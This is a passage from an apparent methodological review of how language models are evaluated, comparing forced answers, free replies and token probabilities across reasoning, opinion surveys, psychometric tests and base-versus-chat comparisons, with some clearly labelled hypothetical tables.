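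Now take the set that contains only the correct answer $a^*$. The largest difference over all sets is at least as large as the difference for this one, so

$$P_{\text{free}}(a^*) - P_{\text{forced}}(a^*) \le d_{\text{TV}}(P_{\text{free}}, P_{\text{forced}})$$

If free continuations are correct with probability 0.9 and forced answers with probability 0.2, the cue has changed the distribution of answers by at least 0.7.

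The proof is sound for sampled answers, but the experiment used greedy decoding for the forced ones. Suppose the cue changes nothing, and in both conditions the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.6. The distance is then zero. But sampled free answers are right 40% of the time and the greedy forced answer is always wrong, so the measured gap is 0.4 and the bound fails.

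A weaker bound still holds if the correct answer can be written in only one way. A wrong greedy answer then means that the correct answer's forced probability is at most 0.5. If it were higher, each of the answer's tokens would have a probability above 0.5 given the tokens before it, and greedy decoding would produce the answer. On a problem where free continuations are right at least 75% of the time, the gap between that rate and the forced probability is therefore at least 0.25. The 75% is a rough estimate, because there are only eight samples per problem.

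Even where a bound holds, it doesn't explain the gap. The researchers attribute the gap to the cue, which interrupts the model with text it wouldn't have written. But the free answers also come after much more reasoning. The gap shrank as the cut moved later, as the researchers predicted, but it would also shrink if the model were just closer to finishing its calculation.

### Does the model already know the answer?

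The preprint's subtitle claims that models know the answer before they can say it. Free continuations are weak evidence for this because the model can keep computing as it writes them. On 100 MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-32B's continuations from the 10% cut averaged 2,276 tokens, compared with 2,163 remaining in the original reasoning, so the model did about as much work to reach the answer as it would have done without the cut.

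The model could also do nearly as well with no earlier reasoning. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* compared continuations with eight fresh attempts decided by majority vote, on problems that the model could solve. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, fresh attempts got 87.6% and continuations from the first tenth of the reasoning got 89.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, the first tenth added between 0.2 and 3.4 points for the four configurations compared. The vote may have helped the fresh attempts, so the first tenth could contribute somewhat more than these differences suggest. But if recovering an answer after a tenth of the reasoning shows that the model knows it, then the model also knew nearly all of these answers before it began reasoning.

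The researchers also replaced 30% of the tokens in the early reasoning with random ones on 50 problems, and the success rate fell only from 97.5% to 94.8%. They take this to mean that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state. But the success rate would also stay high if the model could solve the problems without that text.

Another comparison in the preprint suggests that the early reasoning matters much more. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B scored 53.0% with eight fresh attempts and 83.3% with the researchers' method, which starts from partial reasoning. But the fresh-attempt scores look unreliable. On MATH-500, the majority vote scored 71.8%, although a single complete attempt gets 82%, and voting shouldn't lower the score by ten points. Since 71.8% is 87.6% of 82%, the calculation may have counted every problem outside the solvable subset as a failure.

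Lei and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that forcing an answer fails because the model loses the chance to work it out, since the opening words of an answer did little harm when they were in the user's message. The number of tokens used by the preprint's own method for stopping early also supports this explanation. The method cuts the main line of reasoning short and takes the majority answer of the eight continuations, which shortens the wait if they run in parallel. But in total, the model writes about three to five times as many tokens as it would in one complete reply.

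### Forecasts that reasoning barely changes

Reasoning matters much less in some tasks. In the preprint *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. Each prompt contained a question and retrieved news articles, and the answers were a few words long. To force an answer, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning block followed by the marker that opens the answer. They collected ten forced and ten free answers to each question.

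The forced answer matched the model's most common free answer on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets from a different news source. Reasoning improved accuracy on the main set by only 1.9 points. The model's stated confidence also changed little with reasoning. Questions that got high confidence without reasoning usually got high confidence with it (rank correlation 0.90).

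The 67% may understate how early the model settles on an answer, because free answers also vary from one run to the next. When an 8-billion-parameter forecaster from the same developer answered a question freely many times, only about 66% of its answers agreed with its most common one, even at the lowest sampling temperature tested, where the output varies least. A useful control would compare two batches of free answers from the same model.

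Reasoning changed many answers but rarely corrected them. When the forced answer was wrong, the correct answer became the most probable one after reasoning in only 4% of cases. The model kept the same wrong answer in 72% and presumably moved to a different wrong one in the remaining quarter or so. Sarfati and colleagues add that when the forced answer was wrong, the correct one was usually missing from the model's candidates. They conclude that confident errors of this kind come from real ignorance.

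This kind of forecaster mostly needs the right information. The 8-billion-parameter version was right on 86–94% of questions when the articles mentioned the correct answer and on only 26–33% when they didn't. Picking a name out of an article can take a single step, but reasoning can't supply a name that is neither in the prompt nor learned in training. For an alternating sum of 100 numbers, by contrast, the prompt contains all the information needed, but the model has to calculate.

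The experiments also force the answer at different moments. The mathematics cue interrupts a calculation that has just begun, whereas the forecasting cue presents the reasoning as finished. The headline figures also measure different things. The 67% is agreement with the model's own usual answer, so GPT-OSS-120B's 70-point gap should instead be compared with the 1.9-point gain in accuracy.

### Probabilities before and after a rationale

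Written reasoning can also make a reading worse. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, a preprint from September 2026, tests models that predict whether a shopper will respond to an offer, such as by redeeming a coupon. The researchers compared the probabilities of YES and NO before and after the model wrote a short rationale. Most of the models were versions of Qwen3.5-27B with different further training.

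The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a shopper who responded gets a higher score than one who didn't. The figure before the slash is from the reading taken without a rationale, and the figure after the slash is from the reading taken after a rationale.

| Further training | Grocery coupons, Southeast Asia | Online vouchers, Southeast Asia | Grocery campaigns, US |
|---|---|---|---|
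| None (labelled "Base") | 0.591 / 0.613 | 0.637 / 0.612 | 0.786 / 0.747 |
| Decisions from several retail tasks | 0.697 / 0.682 | 0.664 / 0.580 | not tested |
| Answers by invented customers | 0.626 / 0.531 | 0.664 / 0.519 | not tested |
| Decisions preceded by rationales | 0.721 / 0.584 | 0.683 / 0.558 | 0.790 / 0.698 |
| Decisions from the same dataset | not tested | not tested | 0.808 / 0.778 |

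Readings taken without a rationale ranked shoppers better in 12 of 13 comparisons, including two that the table leaves out. One of these used GPT-5.5, whose interface doesn't provide token probabilities, so the researchers asked it for a number before or after its prose, which gave AUCs of 0.824 and 0.810 respectively. The other is probably a task about products withdrawn from sale, where the model put all 380 customers in the same category after writing a rationale. Reading its probabilities directly gave an AUC of 0.766.

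A sign test gives a *p*-value of about 0.003 for 12 out of 13, but the test requires independent comparisons. These aren't independent, because nearly all use relatives of one model and several use the same shoppers. The direction is still fairly consistent among the models with retail training.

The effect of leaving out the rationale is less consistent for the model labelled "Base". The reading without a rationale was 2.2 points worse on the grocery coupons, 2.5 points better on the vouchers and 3.9 points better on the US campaigns. The abstract mentions only the first result, so an untuned model appears to benefit from reasoning. That result has no confidence interval and could also be noise. "Base" here means only that the researchers gave the model no retail training, not that it is a base model in the usual sense.

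The content of the rationales seems to make the predictions worse. For the grocery coupons, the strongest predictor in the prompt was how often the customer had redeemed coupons before. In the model trained to write rationales, the rank correlation between this redemption rate and the prediction fell from 0.72 to 0.31 after the model wrote a rationale. Only 17% of the rationales mentioned the rate, and they tended to give a plausible story about a price-conscious shopper instead. For the vouchers, an empty or neutral reasoning block left the AUC almost unchanged, so the format alone didn't make the predictions worse.

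The method that ranks cases best can give poor probability estimates. About 20% of the shoppers in the coupon test redeemed their coupon, but the model trained on several retail tasks gave YES an average probability of 76% before any rationale. Its Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, was 0.469, while always forecasting 20% would score about 0.16. After a rationale, the score improved to 0.219. Asking for a likelihood from 0 to 100 with no rationale gave a score of 0.149 and ranked shoppers nearly as well as the token probabilities, with an AUC of 0.689 against 0.697.

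### Available answers and stable answers

An answer is available at some point in the reasoning if a given way of asking produces it there. It is stable if the same way of asking keeps producing it from then on. Early answering at a single point in the reasoning can test availability but not stability.

A model may be able to give the correct answer partway through its reasoning but not later. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, free continuations from Qwen3-32B's reasoning on MATH-500 were correct 81.0% of the time when the reasoning was cut off halfway, but only 67.5% of the time when it was cut off at 90%. Part of this drop may come from a length limit. Each continuation could be at most twice as long as the remaining reasoning, which left little room near the end for the model to check its work. In the same study, Qwen3-8B wrote the correct answer on 29 problems and later replaced it with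 a wrong one.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that, with greedy decoding, restarting a model from several points in its own reply can't show whether its answer is stable. The model will reproduce the rest of the original reply from any point in it, so it always reaches the same answer.

Their preprint instead follows the model's probabilities through the reply. For a yes-or-no question, they add up the probabilities of the chosen ways of writing each answer at every token position $t$, then compute

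$$\delta_t = \log P_t(\text{yes}) - \log P_t(\text{no})$$

A positive value favours yes. The model counts as committed from the earliest point at which $\delta_t$ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88% for that answer after rescaling), provided that $\delta_t$ does not then change sign before the answer appears in the text. The lead is the number of tokens between this point and the visible answer.

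Zhang and colleagues measured this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model had to fill in a short template ending with its verdict either on whether the sum of four numbers was even or on which of two sums was larger.

| Task | Average tokens before the verdict | Average lead | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43.1 | 17.4 | 100% |
| The same, with different instructions | 53.8 | 19.7 | 100% |
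| The same, with "affirmative" and "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 100% |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 36.6 | 31.1 | 84.4% |

When comparing two sums, the model usually settled on its answer within the first few tokens. In eight replies that gave a wrong answer, the probabilities had favoured that answer for an average of 18.6 tokens before it appeared. Early commitment therefore shows which answer the model will give, but not whether it is correct.

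The size of the lead depends on the template, and a stricter version of the experiment gave shorter leads. An evaluator can identify the commitment point only after the model has finished writing, because the definition requires knowing the eventual answer and checking that no switch occurred. Halfway through a calculation, the model may also be very unlikely to write either verdict next, and the rescaled probabilities would then have the same weakness as any reading with a low option mass. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe $\delta_t$ as a preference between specified wordings and don't claim that it measures belief.

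Training can change how much the written reasoning contributes. In the preprint *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on two-, four- and six-digit addition. The model's developers had trained it on example replies, then on preferences between replies, and finally by rewarding answers that a program could check. Dalton asked each version for the answer alone and, separately, for reasoning followed by an answer.

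Only the final version was significantly more accurate with reasoning, by 6.2 points, and its gain wasn't significantly larger than the first version's. The comparison also leaves out problems on which either reply failed to finish. This removed one of the 384 problems for the first version but 93 for the final version, which often kept writing on six-digit sums without reaching an answer. The 6.2-point gain therefore applies to a subset of problems that is probably easier than the full set.

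Dalton then gave each version the reasoning written by the others and asked for a final answer. Given the same reasoning, all three were about equally accurate, and they all did best with reasoning from the final version. So an answer taken at the end of the reasoning may depend more on which version wrote the reasoning than on which version answers. Probes found information about carried digits in the internal states of the first and final versions with similar accuracy, which suggests that the later training mainly improved what the model wrote.

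## Opinions and choices with no correct answer

Most of the comparisons so far relied on an answer key. When an answer stem more than doubled Gemma-2-9B's score on MMLU, evaluators could tell from the key that the plain prompt had missed answers the model could give. There is no answer key for whether the rich are too highly taxed. If a model agrees that they are when it has to pick an option but disagrees when it writes an essay, evaluators have no key to tell them which reply reflects a lasting disposition, or whether the model has one. A method that forces a choice also can't record a refusal to choose, which may be the most important finding.

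### Forcing a political opinion

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". People respond to each one by choosing from four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found 12 articles that had used the test on language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options.

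Röttger and colleagues first removed that pressure. They showed ten chat models each proposition with the four options, asked for the model's opinion, and counted a reply as valid if it chose exactly one option. Three of the four GPT models and Zephyr never gave a valid reply, and the fourth GPT model gave one. The Llama 2 models gave valid replies to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the propositions. Mistral 7B v0.1 had the highest rate, at only 75.8%.

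Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. The model stressed in 95 of them that it couldn't express an opinion, but it refused to answer in only 6. It presented arguments for both sides in 63 and for one side in 22. A "neutral" option in the test wouldn't have captured these differences.

Next, the researchers tried four instructions of increasing force. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and in the strongest they told the model that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if it didn't choose. Mistral 7B v0.1 always chose an option under all four instructions, while the two GPT-4 versions hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped choosing when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. How often a model chose an option in this experiment therefore depended heavily on how it reacted to pressure.

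The researchers also compared multiple choice with open replies, such as blog posts and opinion pieces, for Mistral 7B v0.1 and one version of GPT-3.5. They worded each request in ten ways. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 propositions under most of the multiple-choice wordings but disagreed with them under most of the open ones. Mistral did the same with 23, and neither model showed the opposite pattern on any proposition.

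This one-sided pattern suggests that the format affected how readily the models agreed with anything, as well as any political position they might have. The open replies weren't entirely free, because the prompts told the models to clearly agree or disagree. The experiment shows that the two formats produced different positions, but it doesn't show what the models would have written without that instruction.

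Small changes in wording also produced contradictions within each format. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions in multiple choice and 13 in open replies, and Mistral on 14 and 10. Röttger and colleagues prefer open replies because they are closer to how people use chatbots. But they caution that these replies may look more stable only because the models tended to disagree with most propositions. They advise researchers to limit their claims to how a model responds in a particular setting.

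### Allowing the model not to choose

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested what happens when a model can decline to take a side. The study asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, and to choose actions in dilemmas where each choice favoured one value over another. In one version the model had to choose, and in the other it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". With these extra options, the models gave a neutral answer to between 48.2% and 100% of the value comparisons, depending on the model, where the forced version would have recorded a preference.

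The researchers then ranked the values by each model's abstract choices and by its choices in the dilemmas, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose in both settings, the rank correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could be neutral in the abstract comparisons only. When models could be neutral in both settings, many had correlations around zero or below. So the same model can appear to act on its stated values or to ignore them, depending on where it is allowed to be neutral.

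Mahajan and colleagues plausibly attribute the rise to the removal of weak preferences. But they left neutral answers out of the rankings, which can leave very little data. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so if a model gives neutral answers on 90% of them, only about 12 preferences remain for the ranking.

Researchers have several ways of counting replies that take no side. Suppose a model is asked the same yes-or-no question ten times and answers "yes" three times, "no" once, and takes no side six times. Leaving out the six gives 75% "yes". *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead divides each unusable reply equally among the options, which would give 60% "yes". Of these methods, only reporting all three shares (30% "yes", 10% "no" and 60% taking no side) shows that the model usually didn't choose.

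### Missing answers in psychological tests

A preprint by Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, treats missing answers as a result in their own right. The researchers gave nine chat models seven psychological questionnaires with a total of 157 items, in Chinese and English, five times each. If a reply contained no valid option, they asked again, up to five attempts in total. After that, 13.32% of the items still had no valid answer.

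DeepSeek-V3.2 left the most items unanswered, at 37.81%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left the fewest, at 1.94%. The rate also depended on the language. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, left 34.06% of items unanswered in English but only 6.45% in Chinese. On one questionnaire, the models left 35.56% of the items about extraversion unanswered, but less than 3.4% of those about dominance or sadistic impulses. This may be because models have no social life to describe but can easily reject statements that endorse cruelty.

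Models differ consistently in which items they leave unanswered, and dropping those items as ordinary missing data would hide this difference. A classifier given only the list of unanswered items could identify the model in roughly 67–78% of cases, compared with 11% by chance. Dropping the items would also make some scores misleading, since a model's extraversion score would come only from the extraversion items it answered.

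The 13.32% doesn't show how often the models declined on the first attempt. If a model declines an item 80% of the time, five independent attempts will leave it unanswered only 33% of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Some non-answers may also have a technical cause, because the researchers limited replies to 32 tokens and a model that began with an explanation might have been cut off before choosing an option. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their figure combines refusals, statements that an item doesn't apply to an AI, and unreadable output.

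### Answering habits that look like traits

Even when a model answers every item, its score may reflect a habit of choosing high or low numbers. The preprint *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) tested for this using items that point in opposite directions. Someone who scores high on neuroticism should agree with "I worry about things", a forward item, and disagree with "I keep my cool", a reverse item. Someone who tends to agree with everything will agree with both.

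Let $\bar{R}_f$ be a respondent's average answer to the forward items, $\bar{R}_r$ the average answer to the reverse items, and $m$ the midpoint of the scale. The estimated trait $\hat{\theta}$ and the estimated bias $\hat{b}$ are then

$$\hat{\theta} = m + \frac{\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r}{2}, \qquad \hat{b} = \frac{\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r}{2} - m$$

A model that answered 4 to every item on a scale from 1 to 5 would have an estimated trait of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. The same model would have looked fairly neurotic if the test had used only forward items, and fairly calm if it had used only reverse items. Five of the 56 models in the study did give the same number for every item.

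On a 300-item personality test, Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to this bias, compared with 9–16% of the variation among about 21,000 people. People who gave high answers to forward items tended to give low answers to reverse items, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Across models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81.

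This is strong evidence against ranking models by their raw personality scores. But the percentages describe differences between models, so the bias would also account for most of the variation if the models had real but very similar traits. The researchers restricted the output of the 46 open models to valid answers but searched the text of the 10 proprietary models for an answer. The proprietary models showed less bias. Meyer and colleagues connect this with the models' greater capability, but the difference in method may have contributed.

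### When "yes" means "no"

A reply can also be read in two contradictory ways. Asked "Do you not agree with what Finn did?", a person who disapproves might say "Yes, I don't agree" or "No, I don't agree". A program that counts "yes" as agreement will misclassify the first reply.

In the preprint *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) studied this with eight recent models, six languages and up to 105 short moral stories. In one condition, the model had to start its sentence with "yes" or "no". The researchers classified each reply twice, once by applying a fixed rule to the first word and once by having Claude Sonnet 5 judge the whole sentence.

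The two readings disagreed on an average of 3.3% of the replies that took a side after ordinary questions, and on 31.3% after negative questions. The researchers also scored every story for each model in each language and compared the scores from the two readings. The median correlation was 0.99 after ordinary questions and 0.67 after negative ones. After negative questions, the judged sentences still agreed closely with sentences the models had written without having to start with "yes" or "no" (median correlation 0.94), so the requirement had barely changed the judgments but had made the first word a poor guide to them.

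No single rule for interpreting the first word would fix this. In English, "yes" usually came with the negative statement after "Do you not agree?" but almost never after "Don't you think?" For a Japanese question meaning "Do you not oppose?", three models tended to use "yes" with the negative statement, while three others tended to use it with the positive one.

The judge can make mistakes. More thorough model judges checked replies where the two readings conflicted. They agreed with the sentence reading in 93–96% of the replies to negative questions, but in only about half of the replies to ordinary questions. Native readers agreed with the judge on 95.5% of 400 replies, but none of the 400 were in Korean or French.

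### One-word answers and decisions to act

Sometimes forcing a short answer changes very little. In the preprint *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), 105 models responded to 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Any tree was an acceptable answer, and the study measured how often the models gave the same one. Parikh then repeated the requests without the one-word instruction and recorded the first answer each reply committed to. "Oak" made up 94% of the one-word answers and 95% of the free ones. "Rose" fell from 93% to 85%, and "blue" from 81% to 77%.

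The most common answer did change with the format when the answers were people's names. Picasso was the most common painter in one-word replies, at 59%, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common in free replies, probably because Picasso, unlike van Gogh, usually goes by one word. Parikh also ranked the models by how unusual their answers were, and the rankings from one-word and free replies had a correlation of only 0.58. One-word answers were therefore a good guide to the most popular tree, but a much weaker guide to which models are unconventional.

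Format had a larger effect in *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a preprint about AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks such as sending emails or deleting files. In each scenario, the model receives a user's instruction and a proposed action, and must decide whether to act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. For example, the user might ask it to clean up generated files, and the proposed action might be to delete one permanently. The right decision is often debatable, and three human annotators all agreed on only 79 of 156 scenarios.

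Pochampally presented 48 of the scenarios to ten models in five formats: the original menu, that menu with the options in varied order, a shorter version, a version written as a policy, and an open question. The share of cases in which a model chose to act varied across formats by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. Models that answered repeated questions less consistently also tended to change more between formats, so the format may matter most when a model has no firm answer. When the correct decision followed from an explicit rule, the three models tested got nearly every case right.

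The open question produced 1,440 replies, of which 1,310 could be matched to one of the four decisions. An evaluator who uses open questions has to exclude the unmatched replies (9% here), code them separately or ask again.

All of these formats ask the model to judge an action, so they don't show what it would do. When Pochampally turned the 48 scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, every model paused to ask the user less often. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because the models no longer saw a proposed action and had to work out what to do themselves.

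### The dispute over forced choice

Forced choices are easy to collect and compare. In a pilot for the one-word study, Parikh instead measured how much the content of free replies differed between models, and the Chinese model ernie-4.5 seemed the most unusual. The difference turned out to come from its long-windedness and formatting. Its one-word answers placed it in the more conventional half of the models.

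Forced choices can also give much the same result as free replies. In Huang and colleagues' study, the moral stories' scores from choices between two lettered statements had a median correlation of 0.92 with their scores from free replies. But the stories ranged from acceptable behaviour to clear violations, and any two reasonable methods should agree about the extremes. Also, only 85% of free replies took a side, compared with 99% of lettered choices, and the comparison left out the free replies that didn't.

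Free replies are closer to what users see, but they aren't always more stable. On MMLU, Wang and colleagues found written answers more stable than first-token readings for most of the models tested. But when Shen and colleagues changed the prompt style on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, neither written answers nor the probabilities of option letters were consistently more stable. Scoring the full text of each option, such as "A. Strongly agree", gave the most stable results on average.

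Some of that stability may come from the scoring formula, because Shen and colleagues normalised each option's probability for length before rescaling, which makes the options look more evenly matched. If two options of two tokens each have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.05, rescaling them directly gives 94% and 6%, but normalising for length first gives 80% and 20%. When a new prompt reverses the model's preference, the normalised figures change less. This could help explain why full-option scoring had the smallest shifts in probability for every model. It explains less about why the top-ranked option changed less often with full-option scoring, which Shen and colleagues report for three models.

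Shen and colleagues also point out that a method that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but meaningless. They therefore checked whether a model's measured values matched its ratings of actions in everyday situations, such as whether to take in elderly parents. The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 for all the methods. Written answers had higher correlations for two Qwen models, around 0.4, but this advantage was not consistent across models.

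Other choices can matter as much as the format. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) used the same survey in three languages and found that asking for reasoning first and sampling instead of greedy decoding both changed the results significantly. Depending on the set-up, a study could overestimate or underestimate how closely a model's values resemble people's. This also matters for research that uses models to simulate survey respondents.

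Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, defend forced choice, arguing that it ranks models consistently. They had 20 models choose between two reasonable courses of action in 224 situations, and counted how often each model chose the option that expressed a particular value. Changing the topic, the model's role, the language or the sampling temperature sometimes shifted the scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed much more similar than chance would predict.

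That consistency could partly reflect a preference for the second option. Didenko and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order, and in 129 of the 141 cases where a check of the wording could identify which option expressed the counted value, it was the second. A model that tends to choose the second option would score high under every topic, role, language and temperature, so its rank would be stable because of the order of the options rather than the value. Huang and colleagues found a preference of this kind in their lettered choices, equivalent to choosing the second option about 55% of the time. Didenko and colleagues found no substantial effect of order in a pilot, but they no longer have the details of its size or results, and they plan to repeat the test on some models with the options swapped.

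Didenko and colleagues also cite STONIC, a study that compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with what the same models wrote about concrete situations. The median rank correlation across 14 comparisons was 0.04, or practically none. They take this as a reason to use one format instead of combining several. It is equally a reason not to assume that forced choices predict what a model will write. An evaluator who uses forced choices to save money can check whether they do by collecting free replies to a sample of the same questions.

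## Comparing base models with chat models

Researchers compare a base model with the chat model made from it to find out what the extra training changed. But the same prompt can set the two models different tasks. Given only the question about Australia's parliament, a base model may continue with another quiz question. A chat model responds to the question as a request, but it may begin with a courtesy, a hedge or a refusal before naming a city. Counting the replies that name an answer therefore partly measures how often each model responded to the text as a question to answer.

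### How the set-up changes the named-answer rate

The chat template helps the chat model but may confuse the base model, which may rarely have seen the template's markers in training. Giving both models the template therefore doesn't necessarily make the test fairer.

Worked examples (questions with their answers) make a base model more likely to reply with a short answer and a chat model less likely to start with an introduction. More replies may name an answer without more of them being correct, as Wiegreffe and colleagues found for some base models.

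A stop rule ends the reply when a certain string appears, often a line break. This works for a base model that writes "Melbourne" and starts a new question on the next line. But if a chat model writes "Great question!" followed by a line break, the same rule would cut it off before it names a city. Without the rule, the base model may write and answer several more questions, and a program that takes the last city in the text would record the wrong one.

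Length limits have a similar effect. A limit of 20 tokens is enough for "Melbourne" but may cut a chat model off during its introduction. A limit of 1,000 tokens lets the chat model finish but gives a base model more room to mention a city by accident.

### A crossed design

A crossed design tests every combination of conditions. Here, two models, two prompts and three readings make twelve combinations. The evaluator uses the same questions, coding rule and length limit for all of them.

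For the first prompt, both models receive the same plain text, which consists of the label "User", the question, and then the label "Assistant" at the end. This shared completion prompt shows where the reply begins without requiring the model to state an answer. Ending with "Answer:" wouldn't work for the free reply, because that word is already an answer stem.

For the second prompt, each model gets its usual format. The chat model gets its chat template, and the base model gets five worked examples followed by the question. With both prompts, the evaluator collects a free reply, then a forced answer after the stem "The answer is", and finally the probabilities of the candidate answers immediately after the same stem.

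If the base model and the chat model get the same prompt, a difference in their results can't come from different wording, although one model may still perform better with that prompt. Giving each model its usual kind of prompt tests it under conditions that suit it, but a difference could then come from the model or the prompt. A result that holds with both methods is more convincing than a result that holds with only one.

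The table gives hypothetical named-answer rates for 1,000 factual questions. It omits token probabilities, for which the evaluator would report accuracy and option mass instead.

| Prompt | Reading | Base model | Chat model | Chat minus base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Free reply | 35% | 70% | 35 points |
| Shared | Forced answer | 96% | 99% | 3 points |
| Usual | Free reply | 91% | 78% | −13 points |
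| Usual | Forced answer | 99% | 99% | 0 points |

With the shared prompt, the chat model answers more often than the base model in free replies, by 35 points. Forcing an answer reduces the gap to 3 points. When the prompt includes worked examples, the base model answers more often in free replies.

The difference shrinks partly because neither model's answer rate can exceed 100%. In free replies, the base model failed to answer about twice as often as the chat model (65% against 30%). When forced to answer, it failed four times as often (4% against 1%), so someone who cares about the remaining failures could reasonably say that the difference grew.

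The number of correct answers tells the evaluator more about why the models didn't answer. These figures, also invented, are for the shared prompt.

| | Base, free | Base, forced | Chat, free | Chat, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named answers | 350 | 960 | 700 | 990 |
| Correct answers | 175 | 480 | 490 | 520 |
| Accuracy when named | 50% | 50% | 70% | 53% |
| Correct, of all questions | 17.5% | 48% | 49% | 52% |

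If each model repeats its free answers when forced, forcing adds 610 answers from the base model, of which 305 are correct. Its free answers were also 50% correct, so whether it answered freely had little to do with whether it could name the right city. For the chat model, forcing adds 290 answers, of which only 30 are correct, so most of the questions it had left unanswered were ones it would have got wrong.

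In this example, most of the base model's shortfall in free replies comes from not stating answers that it can state when forced. This is a finding about how the models answer, and it doesn't show that they know almost the same amount. Some of the forced answers may be guesses, a model may answer wrongly even when it has stored the fact, and instruction training can also lead a model to give confident wrong answers. Similar totals can also come from different knowledge. With 480 and 520 correct answers out of 1,000, the two models might have no correct answers in common, so the evaluator should compare them question by question.

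### Open questions with and without a suitable format

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026, preprint) reports one of the largest gaps between base and chat models. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 open questions with ideal answers. One question is what a speaker means by "Drop the lore man", and a complete answer has to explain that the speaker could be asking someone to tell the backstory or to leave it out.

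Human experts graded one set of replies. GPT-5.6 Sol graded a second set, which the models wrote in response to reworded questions. The table gives the percentage of the maximum score on the 222 questions that both sets covered. DeepSeek's chat model here is V3, and its reasoning model is R1.

| Family | Grader | Base model | Chat model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | People | 2.5% | 34.9% | 29.7% |
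| Ministral 3 14B | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5% | 27.9% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek | People | 2.7% | 40.5% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.9% | 34.6% | 38.1% |

Blank replies don't explain the base models' low scores. Both models returned text for every reworded question. In the original run, the Ministral base model left 22 of the 236 questions blank, but both base models still scored only 2.9% on the 187 shared questions for which every model in the study returned text. However, a reply can contain text without naming an answer. A reply consisting of another quiz question would count as text and earn no marks, as would a serious but mistaken analysis.

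Foster and colleagues provide good evidence that the base models they tested don't produce useful linguistic analysis when given one question at a time, without worked examples, through a completion or chat interface. Their conclusion that training after the base stage appears necessary for expert linguistic analysis is broader than their design supports. They also limited the base models to shorter replies than the chat versions, and the human graders could see which model had written each reply. Testing whether the base models lack the ability would require at least a run with worked examples and equal length limits.

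Missing answers changed the order of two of the trained models. The Ministral reasoning model gave no readable answer to 757 of the 2,131 reworded prompts (35.5%), and each of these counted as zero. Without them, its score rose from 19.3% to 29.8%, slightly above the instruction-trained version's 28.3% on the same 199 questions. But in the original run, where the reasoning model always returned text, human graders scored it about five points below the instruction-trained version. The reworded prompts it answered may have been easier for it than the rest, and its sampling temperature also differed between the runs.

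Base models can answer open questions when the prompt resembles a document in which an answer comes next. *Emulate or Estimate?*, a preprint by Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), presented survey questions to base models as an interview that broke off after "PARTICIPANT:". Chat models were told to simulate a survey participant and return only the participant's answer. The study used 59 questions on economic issues from an American opinion survey, each with four options that the models didn't see. For every question, each model wrote 100 replies as an unspecified participant and another 100 for each of six groups, such as Democrats or Protestants.

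A model judge then matched the replies to the options. It could use between 79% and 87% of the replies from the three base models. The judge was told to accept a reply with a usable beginning even if the text then ran on into more of the interview, and a stricter rule would probably have given a lower rate. These questions are also much easier than literary analysis, so the contrast with the LALA results doesn't isolate the effect of the format. But the rate of usable replies does show that a base model can usually produce an identifiable answer to an open question without chat training.

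Grief-Albert and colleagues also asked each model to estimate directly what percentage of people would choose each option. The table shows the average total variation distance between each model's distribution of answers and the survey's. Zero is a perfect match, and an even split among the four options would score 0.271.

| Pair | Individual replies, base | Individual replies, chat | Direct estimate, base | Direct estimate, chat |
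|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

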